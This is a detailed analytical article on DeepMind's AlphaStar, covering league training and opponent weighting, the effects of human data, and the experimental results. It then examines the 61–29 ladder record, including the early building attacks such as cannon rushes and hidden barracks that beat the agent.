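The rule matters most when a dangerous opponent is rare. Suppose a league has a hundred players that the agent beats 90% of the time and one exploiter that it beats only 20% of the time. An even mixture would give the exploiter about 1% of the games, and the agent could keep losing to it with almost no effect on its average win rate. Under the squared rule, the exploiter's weight is 0.64 against a total of 1 for all the others, so it gets 39% of the games. Its share shrinks as the agent learns to beat it, and an opponent that the agent beats every time gets no games. Separate evaluation games keep the win rates up to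 date, so an opponent can return if the agent starts losing to it again.

Opponents that are far too strong teach little, because a learner that never wins gets no signal about which of its actions were good. Struggling main agents therefore use a second weight, x(1 − x), which is highest for an opponent that the agent beats half the time. With the same three players, it gives about 17%, 44% and 39%. Main exploiters use this weight too. When one wins less than 20% of its games against a current main agent, it plays that agent's past copies half the time, moving on to stronger copies as it improves.

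Both weights depend only on how often an opponent wins. A past player that lost 90% of its games and won the rest with a single trick would therefore count as an easy opponent, and the agent would rarely practise against it. The agent would face the trick more often only if some other agent learned to win with it regularly. Finding such agents is the exploiters' task, and how well they do it depends on which strategies they are likely to try.

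### What human replays add and what they leave out

Exploration is hard in StarCraft because an agent takes thousands of actions before it learns whether it has won. A random sequence of actions will almost never produce a fleet of aircraft and use it well. DeepMind used human games in three ways to make agents more likely to discover such strategies.

All the agents, including the exploiters, start from the supervised policy, so they can already play a range of human strategies. During reinforcement learning, a penalty also discourages each agent from moving its action probabilities away from those of the supervised policy. The agent therefore keeps trying some human actions that haven't yet helped it win.

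The third method applies to the main agents. In some games, DeepMind gives the agent a summary of a strategy taken from a human replay, which the *Nature* paper calls z. It lists the first 20 units and buildings the player made, and the units, buildings, effects and upgrades that appeared during the game. The agent can earn extra rewards for following this summary. One depends on how many changes would turn the agent's build order into the player's, and others on how closely the rest of its game matches the summary. Each kind of extra reward is switched on with a probability of 25%, so the agent also spends time playing purely to win. In the ladder games, AlphaStar Final received no summary and chose its own strategy.

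These methods made a large difference. In a simplified test, an agent trained without any human data reached an internal rating of 149, below the 418 of the game's "very easy" built-in opponent. The supervised policy scored 936 with no further training. Training that started from this policy reached 1,020, adding the penalty raised the rating to 1,400, and adding the sampled plans raised it to 1,540. Starting from human play therefore added little to what imitation had already achieved, and most of the later gain came once training encouraged the agent to keep trying what people do.

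Human data made the league more varied, because agents kept practising and facing openings that they would otherwise have dropped. This variety can easily disappear. When Han and colleagues copied the league on a much smaller scale, for Zerg only, their main agent settled on one of two early attacks within days.

The human data could also narrow the league. The penalty discourages agents from moving far from human play, and each reset returns an exploiter to the same human starting point. Czarnecki and colleagues say that, in general, starting from imitation gives agents more skill but restricts the strategies they can represent. Liu and colleagues complain that AlphaStar used so much human data that it was more likely to imitate people than to explore. They offer no experiment to support this, and Diego "Kelazhur" Schwimer, a professional who advised DeepMind, thought AlphaStar's strategies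 and style were "entirely its own". Both views could be partly right, since an agent can combine familiar units in unfamiliar ways while staying close to human play.

The sampled plans list what a player builds but contain little about how he uses it. A plan can include a warp prism, but not an instruction to fly it in and out of a base five times to keep an army at home. The supervised policy learns from the actions themselves, but those actions come from games between people. A trick that works only on AlphaStar would rarely appear in those games, because human opponents would see through it and players would stop trying it. MaNa's decoy raids seem to be such a trick. An exploiter could still have found them, but with little help from the human data.

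### What the experiments measured

Vinyals and colleagues trained simplified versions of AlphaStar and compared them to find out which parts of the training mattered. All the reinforcement learning and league comparisons used one map, Kairos Junction, and one match-up, Protoss against Protoss. Each agent trained for at most 10 billion steps, about two and a half days at the full league's pace. The results are therefore evidence about the method, but they don't measure AlphaStar Final itself.

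Adding exploiters helped on two different measures:

| League | Main agents' Elo rating | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With main and league exploiters | 1,824 | 62% |

The Elo rating here measures an agent's average strength against a fixed set of test agents. A gain of 284 points means winning about 67% or 76% of games against the weaker agent, depending on which of the paper's two approximate formulas is used. That is a large improvement for agents trained for no more steps than before.

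Relative population performance compares whole leagues. It is the score one side can expect when each side chooses the best mixture of its own agents, knowing that the other will do the same. A league whose agents all share a weakness does badly, because the other side can choose agents that exploit it. The main agents on their own scored only 6% despite a respectable average rating, which is good evidence that averages hide weaknesses.

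The score that rose to 62% measures the whole league, including exploiters, whose specialised attacks are available for the league's mixture. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that adding agents to a population can never lower its score on this kind of measure. The leagues in DeepMind's test trained separately, so the result doesn't apply to them exactly, but some of the improvement may come from a wider range of attacks rather than fewer weaknesses. DeepMind sent only main agents to the ladder, so the rise in Elo is more relevant to their performance there, though an average can't show whether they still had large weaknesses.

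A second experiment compared ways of choosing opponents, with no exploiters in the league. The last column shows each agent's win rate against the past version of itself that it beat least often, averaged over training.

| Opponents | Elo rating | Minimum win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| Even mixture of past versions | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, favouring hard ones | 1,273 | 70% |
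| Self-play only | 1,519 | 46% |
| Self-play and hard past versions | 1,540 | 71% |

The agent trained by self-play alone was rated only 21 points below the one trained with DeepMind's mixed schedule, the best method. But the self-play agent typically had some earlier version of itself that it beat less than half the time, while the mixed-schedule agent won at least 71% of its games against every past version. The mixed schedule clearly reduced forgetting, but this test did not measure whether it also protected the agent against things it had never seen.

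In the full league, Vinyals and colleagues looked for cycles of three players in which each beat the next at least 70% of the time. Among the Protoss players, they counted about 3 million cycles that involved at least one exploiter and only about 200 among main agents alone. Newer main agents consistently beat older ones, so the main agents seem to have kept improving.

The main exploiters also did worse as training went on, which Vinyals and colleagues take as a sign that the main agents were growing more robust. That is probably right, but each new main exploiter had about a day to find a flaw in an opponent that had been training for weeks. Their poorer results show that flaws had become harder to find in that time and from that starting point, but flaws could still have remained.

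### The seventeen held-out strategies

DeepMind also tested the main agents against opponents from outside the league. It picked 17 strategies by hand, including a cannon rush and an opening with early flying units, and trained a separate validation agent to follow each one. These agents learned in a league without exploiters. The main agents never trained against the validation agents, so they couldn't do well by memorising these particular opponents.

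For all three races, the share of these strategies that the main agent could beat rose steadily during the 44 days. (The chart's caption in *Nature* reverses the result, but the chart's label and the main text agree.) This steady rise is the best evidence in the paper that league training helps against unfamiliar opponents, and it is hard to explain by forgetting or cycles among the main agents.

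However, the standard for beating a strategy was low. Each pairing played 160 games, and the winner needed to win more than 80. A main agent that won 81 games against the cannon rush and lost 79 would have counted as beating it, even though it was still vulnerable to the strategy.

The held-out validation agents were also similar to the main agents. They had the same kind of network, started from the same sort of imitation and followed plans that human players already used. The main agents had practised with plans sampled from human games too, so they may have met similar openings in the league. A validation agent would carry out a cannon rush much as AlphaStar would, whereas a person might hide the first building somewhere else or follow the rush with an unexpected attack. Human players later beat AlphaStar Final with cannon rushes.

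### From league opponents to human ones

Suppose that w(σ) is the chance that an opponent playing strategy σ beats the main agent. DeepMind could measure w for the strategies in its league, L, and find the largest value. But the league contains only some of the strategies that are possible in the game, so

max w(σ) over all strategies ≥ max w(σ) over L.

The agent's results against the league set only a lower limit on how badly it can lose. It could beat every player in the league 90% of the time and still lose every game to someone who plays in a way that none of them does. The results also don't limit how poor its average record against people could be, unless people choose much the same strategies as the league and carry them out in a similar way.

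In principle, an agent's weaknesses could be measured by computing the best possible reply to it and seeing how often that reply wins. This calculation is intractable in large games, so *Approximate exploitability* (2020) proposes training a new agent to exploit the old one and recording how hard that is. AlphaStar's main exploiters do roughly this. An exploiter that succeeds proves that a weakness exists, but one that fails doesn't rule a weakness out, because its search may have been too short or started in the wrong place.

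Balduzzi and colleagues raise the same difficulty for whole populations. Someone who had seen only rock and paper played would think paper was the best strategy until a player tried scissors. The researchers conclude that a finite group of agents can't support strong claims about all the ways of playing a game without further assumptions about that game.

The spinning-top theory provides such an assumption. If styles matter less near the top, a strong league has fewer counter-strategies to cover, and the gaps should shrink as training continues. Czarnecki and colleagues found the expected shape in their StarCraft II data, but the strategies in those data came from AlphaStar's training, so they can't include a style that the league never produced. A person also doesn't need a strong all-round strategy to beat one particular agent.

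An exploiter can play more than a million games against an agent and adjust to tiny changes in its win rate, which no human player can do. It would therefore be surprising if people often found simple weaknesses that exploiters had missed. But a person can work out a plan in the middle of a game, as MaNa did, while an exploiter has to carry out the whole plan by chance often enough for the wins to change its network.

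Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that their ladder test did not measure this danger directly, because players had little chance to study an anonymous opponent over a series of games. In a comment that DeepMind published with the results, MaNa said he could still spot some of the system's weaknesses after the redesign.

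## The ladder record: 61 wins and 29 losses

In the summer of 2019, DeepMind put AlphaStar on the European ladder to test it against people who did not know they were playing a program. AlphaStar Final, the finished system, won 61 of its 90 games there. The 29 losses are the main evidence of how people beat it, but many of them are ordinary losses that any player would have against opponents of similar strength.

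### How the trial worked

Players had to opt in, and Vinyals and colleagues report that most did. They knew they might meet AlphaStar, but not in which game. It played under an anonymous account name, which attracted little notice because people on the ladder often do the same. AlphaStar didn't know who its opponents were. Blizzard's matchmaking system chose the opponents and the maps.

Blizzard had changed the ladder's pool of seven maps a few weeks earlier. DeepMind did not retrain the agents for the new maps, and used only the four old ones still in the pool. Human players may also narrow their choice to four maps, so this was less of an advantage than it sounds.

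DeepMind tested three snapshots of its agent for each race. AlphaStar Supervised had only learned to imitate people, and played 30 games per race. AlphaStar Mid had trained in the league for 27 days and played 60 games per race. AlphaStar Final had trained for 44 days and played 30 games per race, or 90 of the 360 games in total.

The first two snapshots started on new accounts with no rating, and Battle.net updated their ratings after each game as it does for human players. But AlphaStar Mid lost its anonymity after 50 games, and DeepMind ended that part of the trial while the ratings were still rising. Its published place in the top 0.5% of players therefore probably understates its strength.

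Vinyals and colleagues do not explain how players identified the accounts. A new account that climbs almost to the top of the ladder within weeks is conspicuous. Players can also watch a replay after each game and look for unusual habits. Liu, who studied all 90 replays of the final version, found that AlphaStar always moved its camera by jumping to a new place, while people more often scroll. Its openings also hardly varied. Players could have identified AlphaStar from any of these signs, but this is a guess.

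For AlphaStar Final, DeepMind spread the games over several accounts in parallel. It gave each account a starting rating drawn at random from the estimated ratings of AlphaStar Mid, so none had to climb from the bottom. It also stopped using the rating Battle.net displayed and calculated its own from the results.

### Results by race

| AlphaStar Final's race | Wins against Protoss | Wins against Terran | Wins against Zerg | All games | Rating (MMR) |
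|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 11 of 14 | 4 of 4 | 10 of 12 | 25 of 30 | 6,275 |
| Terran | 4 of 8 | 4 of 7 | 10 of 15 | 18 of 30 | 6,048 |
| Zerg | 8 of 14 | 5 of 10 | 5 of 6 | 18 of 30 | 5,835 |
| All | 23 of 36 | 13 of 21 | 25 of 33 | 61 of 90 | |

On a server with about 90,000 ranked players, these ratings put roughly 60 people above the Protoss agent, 130 above the Terran agent and 220 above the Zerg agent. Grandmaster league has room for 200 players, so the Zerg agent was near the cutoff.

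The order of the races had changed during training. Among the agents that only imitated people, Terran was the strongest at 3,947, ahead of Protoss at 3,607 and Zerg at 3,544. The Protoss agent then gained almost 2,700 points and the Terran agent about 2,100. Liu noticed that the Protoss replays come from a later version of the game (4.10.0, against 4.9.3 for the other two) and wondered whether that agent had trained for longer, but the *Nature* paper gives a training time of 44 days for all three.

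In one of the 25 Protoss wins, the opponent quit after one second. In another, the opponent left after losing ten workers in the first three minutes. Liu also describes several Terran wins in which the human gave up while he still had an army or plenty of minerals. A professional playing for prize money would probably have kept playing, so the record may slightly overstate AlphaStar's strength.

### Who beat it

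Liu's tables list each opponent's league, so the record can be split by opponent strength. He labels one Zerg game as Zerg against Zerg but describes Terran units. With that game moved, his tables match the *Nature* results exactly. Each cell gives AlphaStar's wins followed by its losses.

| AlphaStar Final's race | Against Grandmaster players | Against Master players | Against unranked players |
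|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 11–3 | 14–1 | 0–1 |
| Terran | 5–10 | 13–1 | 0–1 |
| Zerg | 7–6 | 11–5 | 0–1 |
| All | 23–19 | 38–7 | 0–3 |

AlphaStar beat Master players easily but won only slightly more than half its games against Grandmasters. Three opponents were unranked, which means Battle.net had not yet placed them in a league, not that they were beginners. Liu thought at least two of them played at Grandmaster level.

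The Terran and Zerg agents won the same number of games but differed in which ranks they lost to. The Terran agent beat almost every Master player and lost two thirds of its games against Grandmasters. The Zerg agent was competitive against Grandmasters but lost to five Master players, who should have been easier to beat. Some of this difference may be luck, because each agent played few games at each rank. It would also fit with the Terran agent losing mostly to better players and the Zerg agent having weaknesses that Master players could exploit.

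Seven of AlphaStar's 29 losses were to Master players, one league below the top. The record doesn't fit the usual summary of the trial, given in the subtitle of Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*, that AlphaStar beats all but the very best humans. Its rating above 99.8% of players means that it would be the favourite against nearly all of them, but it could still lose.

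Liu, by contrast, found the standard of Grandmaster players so uneven that he thought AlphaStar showed little by reaching their level, and he called several of the Grandmasters it beat amateurish. He is a severe judge, but Grandmaster does range from players near the cut-off to world champions.

### How DeepMind calculated the ratings

Blizzard's full formula takes account of how sure the system is about each player. If AlphaStar has rating r and uncertainty u, and its opponent has rating rᵢ and uncertainty uᵢ, then

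P(win) = Φ((r − rᵢ) / (400 √(2 + u² + uᵢ²)))

The uncertainties range from 0.1 for a well-established player to 1.0 for a new one. When both players' uncertainties are 0.1, the square root is about 1.42 and the divisor comes to 568, the figure in the simpler version of the formula.

Suppose AlphaStar is rated 6,200 and its opponent 6,000. Dividing the 200-point gap by 568 gives 0.35, and Φ(0.35) is about 0.64, so AlphaStar should win 64% of such games and lose 36%. If the opponent is new to the system, with an uncertainty of 1.0, the divisor rises to 694 and AlphaStar's chance falls to 61%.

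To rate AlphaStar, DeepMind ran this calculation in reverse. It knew the opponents' ratings and the results, and looked for the value of r that made those results most likely. For example, if a player beats opponents rated 5,800 and 6,000 and then loses to one rated 6,200, a true rating of 6,000 would give those three results chances of 0.64, 0.50 and 0.64, which multiply to 0.20. A rating of 6,200 gives 0.24 and 6,400 gives 0.23. The best estimate is a little under 6,300, but the products are so close that three games are hardly enough to tell which of these ratings is right.

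The method can't rate a player who has won every game, because a higher rating always fits the results better. The *Nature* paper therefore gives no rating for the Protoss agent against Terran, where it won all four games. To check the method, DeepMind applied it to TLO's latest 200 matches and got 6,334, two points from the average that Battle.net reported.

The Terran and Zerg agents each won 18 games but finished 213 rating points apart because the Terran agent faced stronger opponents. Winning 60% of games corresponds to a lead of about 145 points over the average opponent, so the Terran agent's typical opponent must have been rated around 5,900 and the Zerg agent's around 5,700.

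### Why some losses were certain

Battle.net pairs players whose ratings are close, so a player with an accurate rating should lose about half the time. The world's best player loses less often only because there are too few equally strong opponents to pair him with.

AlphaStar Final lost less than a third of its games, probably because its accounts started at the level of AlphaStar Mid and the matchmaking system therefore chose opponents suited to a weaker player. Thirty games spread over several accounts gave the system little chance to adjust. If DeepMind had continued to use the accounts, the system would have chosen stronger opponents and the share of losses would have risen towards half, even with no change in the agents.

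A player rated consistently 200 points above their opponents should lose about 33 of 90 games. AlphaStar lost 29, which corresponds to an average lead of roughly 260 points. Vinyals and colleagues also found that, across different rating gaps, the win rates of both AlphaStar Final and human players rated above 6,000 were close to those predicted by Blizzard's formula. As far as 90 games can show, AlphaStar was not unusually prone to losing to weaker opponents.

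A human player with AlphaStar's ratings would have had about the same record against the same people, so the number of losses is not evidence that AlphaStar had weaknesses such a player would not have. Checking for such weaknesses requires looking at how it lost.

### How much 90 games can settle

AlphaStar's 61 wins in 90 games are compatible with a true win rate of about 58% to 77%, using a 95% confidence interval. The range is much wider for each individual agent. The Protoss agent won 25 of 30 games, which is compatible with a true rate of 66% to 93%. Each of the other two agents won 18 of 30, which is compatible with 42% to 75%.

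If all of an agent's opponents are treated as equally strong, Blizzard's formula implies a 95% range for its rating of plus or minus about 300 points for Protoss and 260 for Terran and Zerg. The Protoss agent was probably better than the Zerg agent, which it outrated by 440 points. The 227-point difference between Protoss and Terran could easily be chance. Results for individual match-ups, such as five wins in six against Zerg, come from too few games to support any conclusion.

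DeepMind's estimate of the uncertainty was lower. Blizzard and professional players, whom it consulted, thought that 60 games would determine a new professional-level player's rating to within 50 points. That seems optimistic, because under Blizzard's formula the typical error is about 90 points even after 60 evenly matched games. The final agent also played only 30 of the 90 games that each race played after its league training began, and AlphaStar Mid played the other 60.

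The main result holds even at the bottom of the Zerg agent's range, where it would be rated nearly 5,600, far above the average ranked player. But the record isn't enough to determine where AlphaStar stood among professionals. The formula gives the Protoss agent about a 46% chance of beating TLO at his average rating, and the error in the agent's rating is large enough that either could be the favourite.

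The trial disappointed some well-informed observers. The machine-learning researcher Alex Irpan had predicted in July 2019 that AlphaStar would beat everyone in blind games. In *Brief Update on AlphaStar Predictions*, Irpan (2019) called this prediction "decidedly wrong". He had assumed that DeepMind would announce a public trial only if it was already sure of the outcome, and afterwards suspected that it had disclosed the trial partly for legal reasons. In February he had also put the chance that AlphaStar would be able to beat any professional in a best-of-five series within a year, with a limit on its actions, at more than 50%. By November he had lowered that to about 45%.

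### What blind games leave out

Vinyals and colleagues chose these conditions to measure AlphaStar's strength while its opponents stayed roughly the same, not how easily people could exploit it in repeated play. The rating calculation multiplies the probabilities of separate game results, which is valid only if one result doesn't change the chances in the next game. If an opponent learns from each game, that assumption fails and no single rating describes AlphaStar's strength.

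Suppose AlphaStar has a 70% chance of beating a certain professional in a single game. If that chance stays the same, it wins a best-of-five series 84% of the time. If the professional instead sees a weakness in the first game, and AlphaStar's chance drops to 40% in every later game, it wins the series only 42% of the time. A trial made up only of first games would show a 70% win rate in both cases.

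AlphaStar Final was more vulnerable in rematches than the December agents were. DeepMind used a different agent in each December game, but on the ladder it used one network with fixed weights for each race. Liu found that the Protoss agent opened almost every game with the same two kinds of raiding unit, and that the Zerg agent built a second base and then ravagers, a kind of mobile artillery, in 28 of its 30 games. A player who knew he was facing AlphaStar could have prepared for these openings.

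Human professionals have predictable habits too, and opponents study them before tournaments, but a professional who keeps losing to the same plan will change something before the next game. AlphaStar could not do so without further training. Anonymity protected it from this kind of preparation, and DeepMind's use of several accounts strengthened that protection. This was reasonable for measuring strength in first meetings, but AlphaStar would probably have lost more than 29 of its 90 games against people who knew what they were playing.

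Players identified AlphaStar Mid near the end of its run, and the games after that came closest to testing whether people played differently against AlphaStar when they recognized it. DeepMind treated the discovery as a fault in the experiment and stopped the run, and the paper doesn't report the results of those games separately.

### Losses to stronger all-round play

In about seven of the 29 losses, Liu's summaries describe no particular trick. The opponent defended well, built a better army and won the battles. The Terran agent had six of these losses and the Protoss agent had one. All twelve of the Zerg agent's losses involved a more specific tactic, such as an early attack with buildings or a decoy. Sorting the losses this way is partly a matter of judgement, since a strong player may also use a trick. But it agrees with the league table, in which Master players beat the Zerg agent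 five times and the Terran agent once.

The Protoss loss was to an unranked player. Liu writes that this opponent took every precaution against AlphaStar's raids, denied it its usual early lead, and then won the last battle. Liu judged AlphaStar slightly worse in every aspect of control, although it averaged 183 effective actions per minute (EPM) to the human's 166.

The Terran agent relied heavily on early raids, using fast vehicles and aircraft to kill workers, and most Master players lost too many to recover. In its losses to Grandmasters, the raids often failed, and the agent had to win an ordinary game against an opponent with a healthy economy. One Protoss opponent teleported stalkers into the agent's base to destroy its tanks, held off its aircraft and wore it down in several attacks. Another retreated patiently as the agent's army advanced, used one group of units to cut off reinforcements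 and closed in with two others. A December agent had beaten MaNa in much the same way, by attacking his army from three sides.

The other four all-round losses were to Zerg players. In one, the opponent repelled AlphaStar's raids, destroyed its second base with six zerglings (small, fast melee units) and won with an army at the game's maximum size. In another, AlphaStar killed some workers early and then lost every battle. All six of the Terran agent's all-round losses were probably long games, because it issued more commands than its average in each. The human players in these games were also quick, averaging 210 EPM, against 179 for all the Terran agent's opponents.

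The fastest of them was the Zerg player in the last of the 30 Terran games, with 256 EPM to AlphaStar's 204. He stopped all of AlphaStar's raids and shot down its transports one after another. After defeating its main attack, he finished the game with zerglings and ultralisks, huge armoured beasts that Zerg can build only late in a game. Liu praises his control and awareness, and says people later learned he was "Sierra", the world's top player.

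This was probably Joona "Serral" Sotala, a Finnish professional who plays Zerg and in 2018 became the first player from outside Korea to win the StarCraft II world championship. The name is similar, and the race, region and description all fit, but the identification is unconfirmed. Liu published his study two years after the game and does not explain how anyone learned the player's name, and Vinyals and colleagues do not name any of AlphaStar's ladder opponents. If it was Serral, the defeat shows little about AlphaStar, since he beat nearly everyone.

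### BlizzCon, November 2019

People could play AlphaStar openly a few days after the *Nature* paper came out. Digital Trends' *BlizzCon 2019 attendees tried to beat Google’s DeepMind A.I. in StarCraft II* (2019) reports that Blizzard set up computers for these games at its fan convention in Anaheim, California, on 1 and 2 November. Blizzard's president, J. Allen Brack, told the audience at the opening ceremony that they would not win, then corrected himself and said "Three of you will win," according to the entertainment site mxdwn (2019).

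He was joking, but visitors did mostly lose, according to *Take That, Humans!*, a newsletter item from the education company DeepLearning.AI. This is hardly surprising, since even a player rated 3,500, in the top 22% of the ladder, would be more than 2,300 points behind AlphaStar's weakest agent. Blizzard's formula gives such a player about one chance in 50,000 of winning, though it is unlikely to be accurate for gaps that large.

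Games against professionals would have been more informative, since the opponents would have known they were playing AlphaStar and could have asked for a rematch. Serral was at the convention for the world championship, where he lost his semifinal to Riccardo "Reynor" Romiti, according to Upcomer's *Dark wins the StarCraft II WCS Global Finals at BlizzCon 2019* (2019). A fan's post from that month seems to refer to a game he played against AlphaStar, but it gives no score. The convention games can't be added to the ladder record without reliable results or details of AlphaStar's settings.

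## Losses to early attacks with buildings

In 13 of AlphaStar Final's 29 ladder losses, the human player put up buildings in or near the agent's bases early in the game. AlphaStar Final lost more games to this kind of attack than to any other. Most of the published detail comes from Liu, who wrote a few sentences on each replay.

### How the attacks work

In a cannon rush, a Protoss player sends a worker to the enemy base before either side has an army. The worker builds a pylon, which powers nearby Protoss buildings, and then photon cannons inside the powered area. According to Blizzard's guide, the attacker also needs a forge, which can be built at home. A finished cannon kills nearby workers and protects the next cannon, so the attacker can advance one cannon at a time until they reach the enemy's economy.

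The defender has very little time. In a game between two Master players recorded in Spawning Tool's *Map: Ultralove* (2025), the Protoss player started a forge at 45 seconds and a cannon at 81 seconds. The Zerg player lost in under three minutes.

The other races have their own versions. Terran players build bunkers, shelters from which infantry can shoot, next to the enemy's second base. Zerg players turn workers into spine crawlers, fixed defences that grow only on creep, the living ground cover around Zerg buildings. Against another Zerg player, the attacker can use the creep already in the enemy's base.

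A player can also hide troop-producing buildings near the enemy, a tactic called a proxy. Terran players do this with barracks, which train infantry. The infantry have a shorter walk and arrive before the defender expects them. In *Game Guide*, an article on Blizzard's site, Nebu describes the Protoss equivalent as common but risky. The attacker usually gives up income to attack early, and falls behind if the attack fails.

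Defending against early attacks with buildings starts with scouting. According to Liquipedia, a StarCraft encyclopedia, an early enemy pylon where a player plans to build a second base may mean a cannon rush. Hidden barracks are harder to find. The defender can check whether buildings are missing from the opponent's base or search the area near their own base.

The defender then has to attack the right targets with enough workers. An answer in *How can I best scout for cannon rush*, a thread on Blizzard's forum, recommends sending at least three workers at each unfinished cannon and two at each enemy worker, and largely ignoring the pylons. Pylons don't shoot, and attacking them gives the cannon time to finish. The defender also needs a second base that is safe to mine from, because an attacker who can't reach the main base may still win by keeping the defender on one base.

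### The thirteen losses

A loss counts here if the human placed fighting or troop-producing buildings in or near AlphaStar's bases early on, and Liu's account suggests that the attack won the game or did lasting damage. The last column is a judgement based on his descriptions.

| AlphaStar's race and game | Opponent | Attack | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss 8 | Zerg, Grandmaster | Spine crawlers | Saw signs, did not respond |
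| Protoss 24 | Protoss, Grandmaster | Cannon behind three pylons | Responded badly |
| Protoss 29 | Protoss, Grandmaster | Cannon between two pylons, then oracles | Responded badly |
| Terran 1 | Terran, Grandmaster | Two hidden barracks | Did not find them |
| Terran 8 | Terran, unranked | Hidden barracks | Unclear |
| Terran 29 | Terran, Grandmaster | Hidden barracks | Found them, responded badly |
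| Zerg 11 | Terran, Master | Hidden barracks | Did not scout |
| Zerg 15 | Protoss, Grandmaster | Cannons at second base | Unclear |
| Zerg 20 | Protoss, Master | Cannons | Unclear |
| Zerg 24 | Protoss, Master | Cannon at second base | Responded badly |
| Zerg 25 | Terran, Master | Bunkers | Unclear |
| Zerg 29 | Zerg, Grandmaster | Zerglings and spine crawlers | Did not scout |
| Zerg 30 | Protoss, Grandmaster | Cannons at second base | Responded badly |

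Terran game 3 is a borderline case. AlphaStar held off a cannon rush but could not set up a second base for a long time, and the Protoss player won a much later battle. Counting it would bring the total to fourteen. In Terran games 13 and 20, the human also built close to AlphaStar's bases, but won with units that become available later in the game. The Protoss player in game 13 used a forward stronghold to support four tempests, which are long-range warships.

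Liu also describes four similar attacks that AlphaStar beat, in Protoss game 26, Terran games 5 and 15, and Zerg game 23. AlphaStar therefore won four of the 17 games with a clear attack of this kind (24%) and 57 of the other 73 (78%).

Liu's notes are short and may leave out attacks that failed quickly, so the gap may be smaller than it looks. Such omissions seem unlikely to explain the whole gap, though. The thirteen losses would match AlphaStar's loss rate in its other games only if there had been about 40 attacks, and Liu would have had to leave out 23 that failed.

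Four of the Zerg agent's five losses to Master players are in the table, so these attacks also explain much of its poor record against them. AlphaStar had the higher rate of effective actions in ten of the thirteen losses, so speed was not the problem.

### Cannon rushes against the Protoss agent

Liu describes Protoss game 29 in the most detail. The human, a Grandmaster, built two pylons in a narrow space near AlphaStar's base and started a cannon between them. AlphaStar sent workers in response, as a person would, but it attacked both the pylons and the unfinished cannon, and its workers became separated. They failed to destroy the cannon before it was ready to fire.

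AlphaStar then defended with an immortal and two shield batteries, buildings that restore the shields of nearby Protoss units. The human sent two oracles, which killed all of AlphaStar's workers. Neither the immortal nor the batteries could shoot at flyers, so the defence against cannons did not protect AlphaStar from the oracles. This happened even though AlphaStar's Protoss agent used oracles to raid its opponents in most of its own games.

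In game 24, another Grandmaster blocked the way with three pylons and built a cannon behind them. AlphaStar lost its workers trying to stop it. The game was evidently very short, since the agent issued 296 commands, compared with an average of 969 in its Protoss games.

In game 26, a Master player tried a cannon rush but, in Liu's judgement, got the details wrong. AlphaStar fought it off and then won the game with raids. Liu thinks AlphaStar had learned to handle the ordinary cannon rush but failed when the opponent changed it slightly. The three games fit that explanation, but the two players who won were also ranked higher than the one who lost.

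Liu calls the tactic in game 29 novel, which is misleading. *Cannon Spots S3 2014*, a forum guide published about five years earlier, recommended a tight wall of three pylons to keep workers away from the cannon. AlphaStar's human training games very probably included some examples of the tactic, but seeing a few would not necessarily have taught it how to beat them. DeepMind's lenient held-out test had included a cannon rush too.

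### The attack AlphaStar saw coming

Protoss game 8 is the clearest case of AlphaStar having useful information and not acting on it. Its scouting worker reached the Zerg player's base and found no second base, which Zerg players usually build early. AlphaStar also saw three Zerg workers leaving the base. It carried on as normal, and the human won with spine crawlers.

A good player would have wondered what the Zerg was spending money on instead of a second base. Spine crawlers must be built on creep, a ground covering that Protoss bases lack, so a spine-crawler rush against Protoss usually begins with workers crossing the map to build a hatchery, the main Zerg building, which spreads creep. Three workers on the move and the lack of a second base should at least have prompted AlphaStar to search the area around its own base.

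Liu said that AlphaStar did not realise what was coming, but he inferred this from its actions, which were all he could see. The network may instead have detected the danger but estimated it to be small. The replay is consistent with either explanation, and in both cases AlphaStar gained nothing from the scouting.

### The Zerg agent's second base

The Zerg agent built an early second base in all 30 games. This normal opening gives a strong economy, but it leaves a player with few troops and a building to defend away from the main base. Against Protoss, the agent lost four of the five games in which Liu mentions cannons and won seven of the other nine.

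In game 30, the human built cannons at the second base, and AlphaStar's workers wandered around them until many had died. Liu says only that a cannon rush won game 20 and that the Zerg agent may have trained less against this attack. In game 24, AlphaStar's response to a single cannon was disorganized. Its economy stayed poor, and the human later drew its army away with a warp prism. In game 15, the human blockaded the second base with cannons, then followed with stalkers and immortals.

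Human players have a standard attack much like the ones in games 15 and 24. Liquipedia's *PartinG's "Adios Amigo" Cannon Rush (vs. Zerg)* describes a professional's version, in which the attacker walls in the first cannon, adds more cannons and shield batteries, and then builds two immortals and a warp prism. The guide advises abandoning the plan if the Zerg doesn't begin with a second base. AlphaStar always began with one.

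The exception was game 23, which AlphaStar won. Cannons destroyed its second base, but it had set up two more elsewhere, while the Protoss player was slow to expand. AlphaStar later split its army and attacked from the side. Liu blames the human's carelessness for the loss, but AlphaStar's move to other bases was also a sensible response.

Terran players beat the agent in similar ways. In game 25, it lost its second and third bases to bunkers. It survived for a while by controlling its ravagers well, but lost to another attack when it rebuilt the third base. In game 11, it built its second base without scouting and took heavy losses from hidden barracks, then handled an air raid badly.

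Game 29 was the Zerg agent's only loss to another Zerg. The agent went straight for a second base, and the human arrived with six zerglings and six workers. The workers began turning into spine crawlers inside AlphaStar's base, and AlphaStar soon lost.

### Hidden barracks against the Terran agent

The Terran agent lost three of its seven games against Terran players, all to hidden barracks. In game 1, it sent a worker to search near its base, but the human had placed two barracks where the worker did not look. In game 8, the barracks and early reapers (infantry that can jump up cliffs) kept AlphaStar from developing its second base. The human then defended well against AlphaStar's raids.

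AlphaStar did find the barracks in game 29, but reapers still delayed its second base. It then tried to build one far away, but the human found it. AlphaStar kept sending workers there without turning them back, and they died on the way.

AlphaStar sometimes responded well to barracks rushes, and won two games against them. In game 15, a worker found the barracks, and AlphaStar immediately built a bunker. The human still gained an early advantage, but AlphaStar recovered by using its workers to help defend and by building banshees, aircraft that can turn invisible. In game 5, AlphaStar repelled the rush and took the lead with its own raids.

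### Scouting by race

Liu recorded whether AlphaStar sent a worker to scout in each game. Two Protoss games have no entry, and one of those ended after one second.

| AlphaStar's race | Against Protoss | Against Terran | Against Zerg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 0 of 13 | 4 of 4 | 11 of 11 |
| Terran | 0 of 8 | 5 of 7, near its own base | 0 of 15 |
| Zerg | 0 of 14 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 6 |

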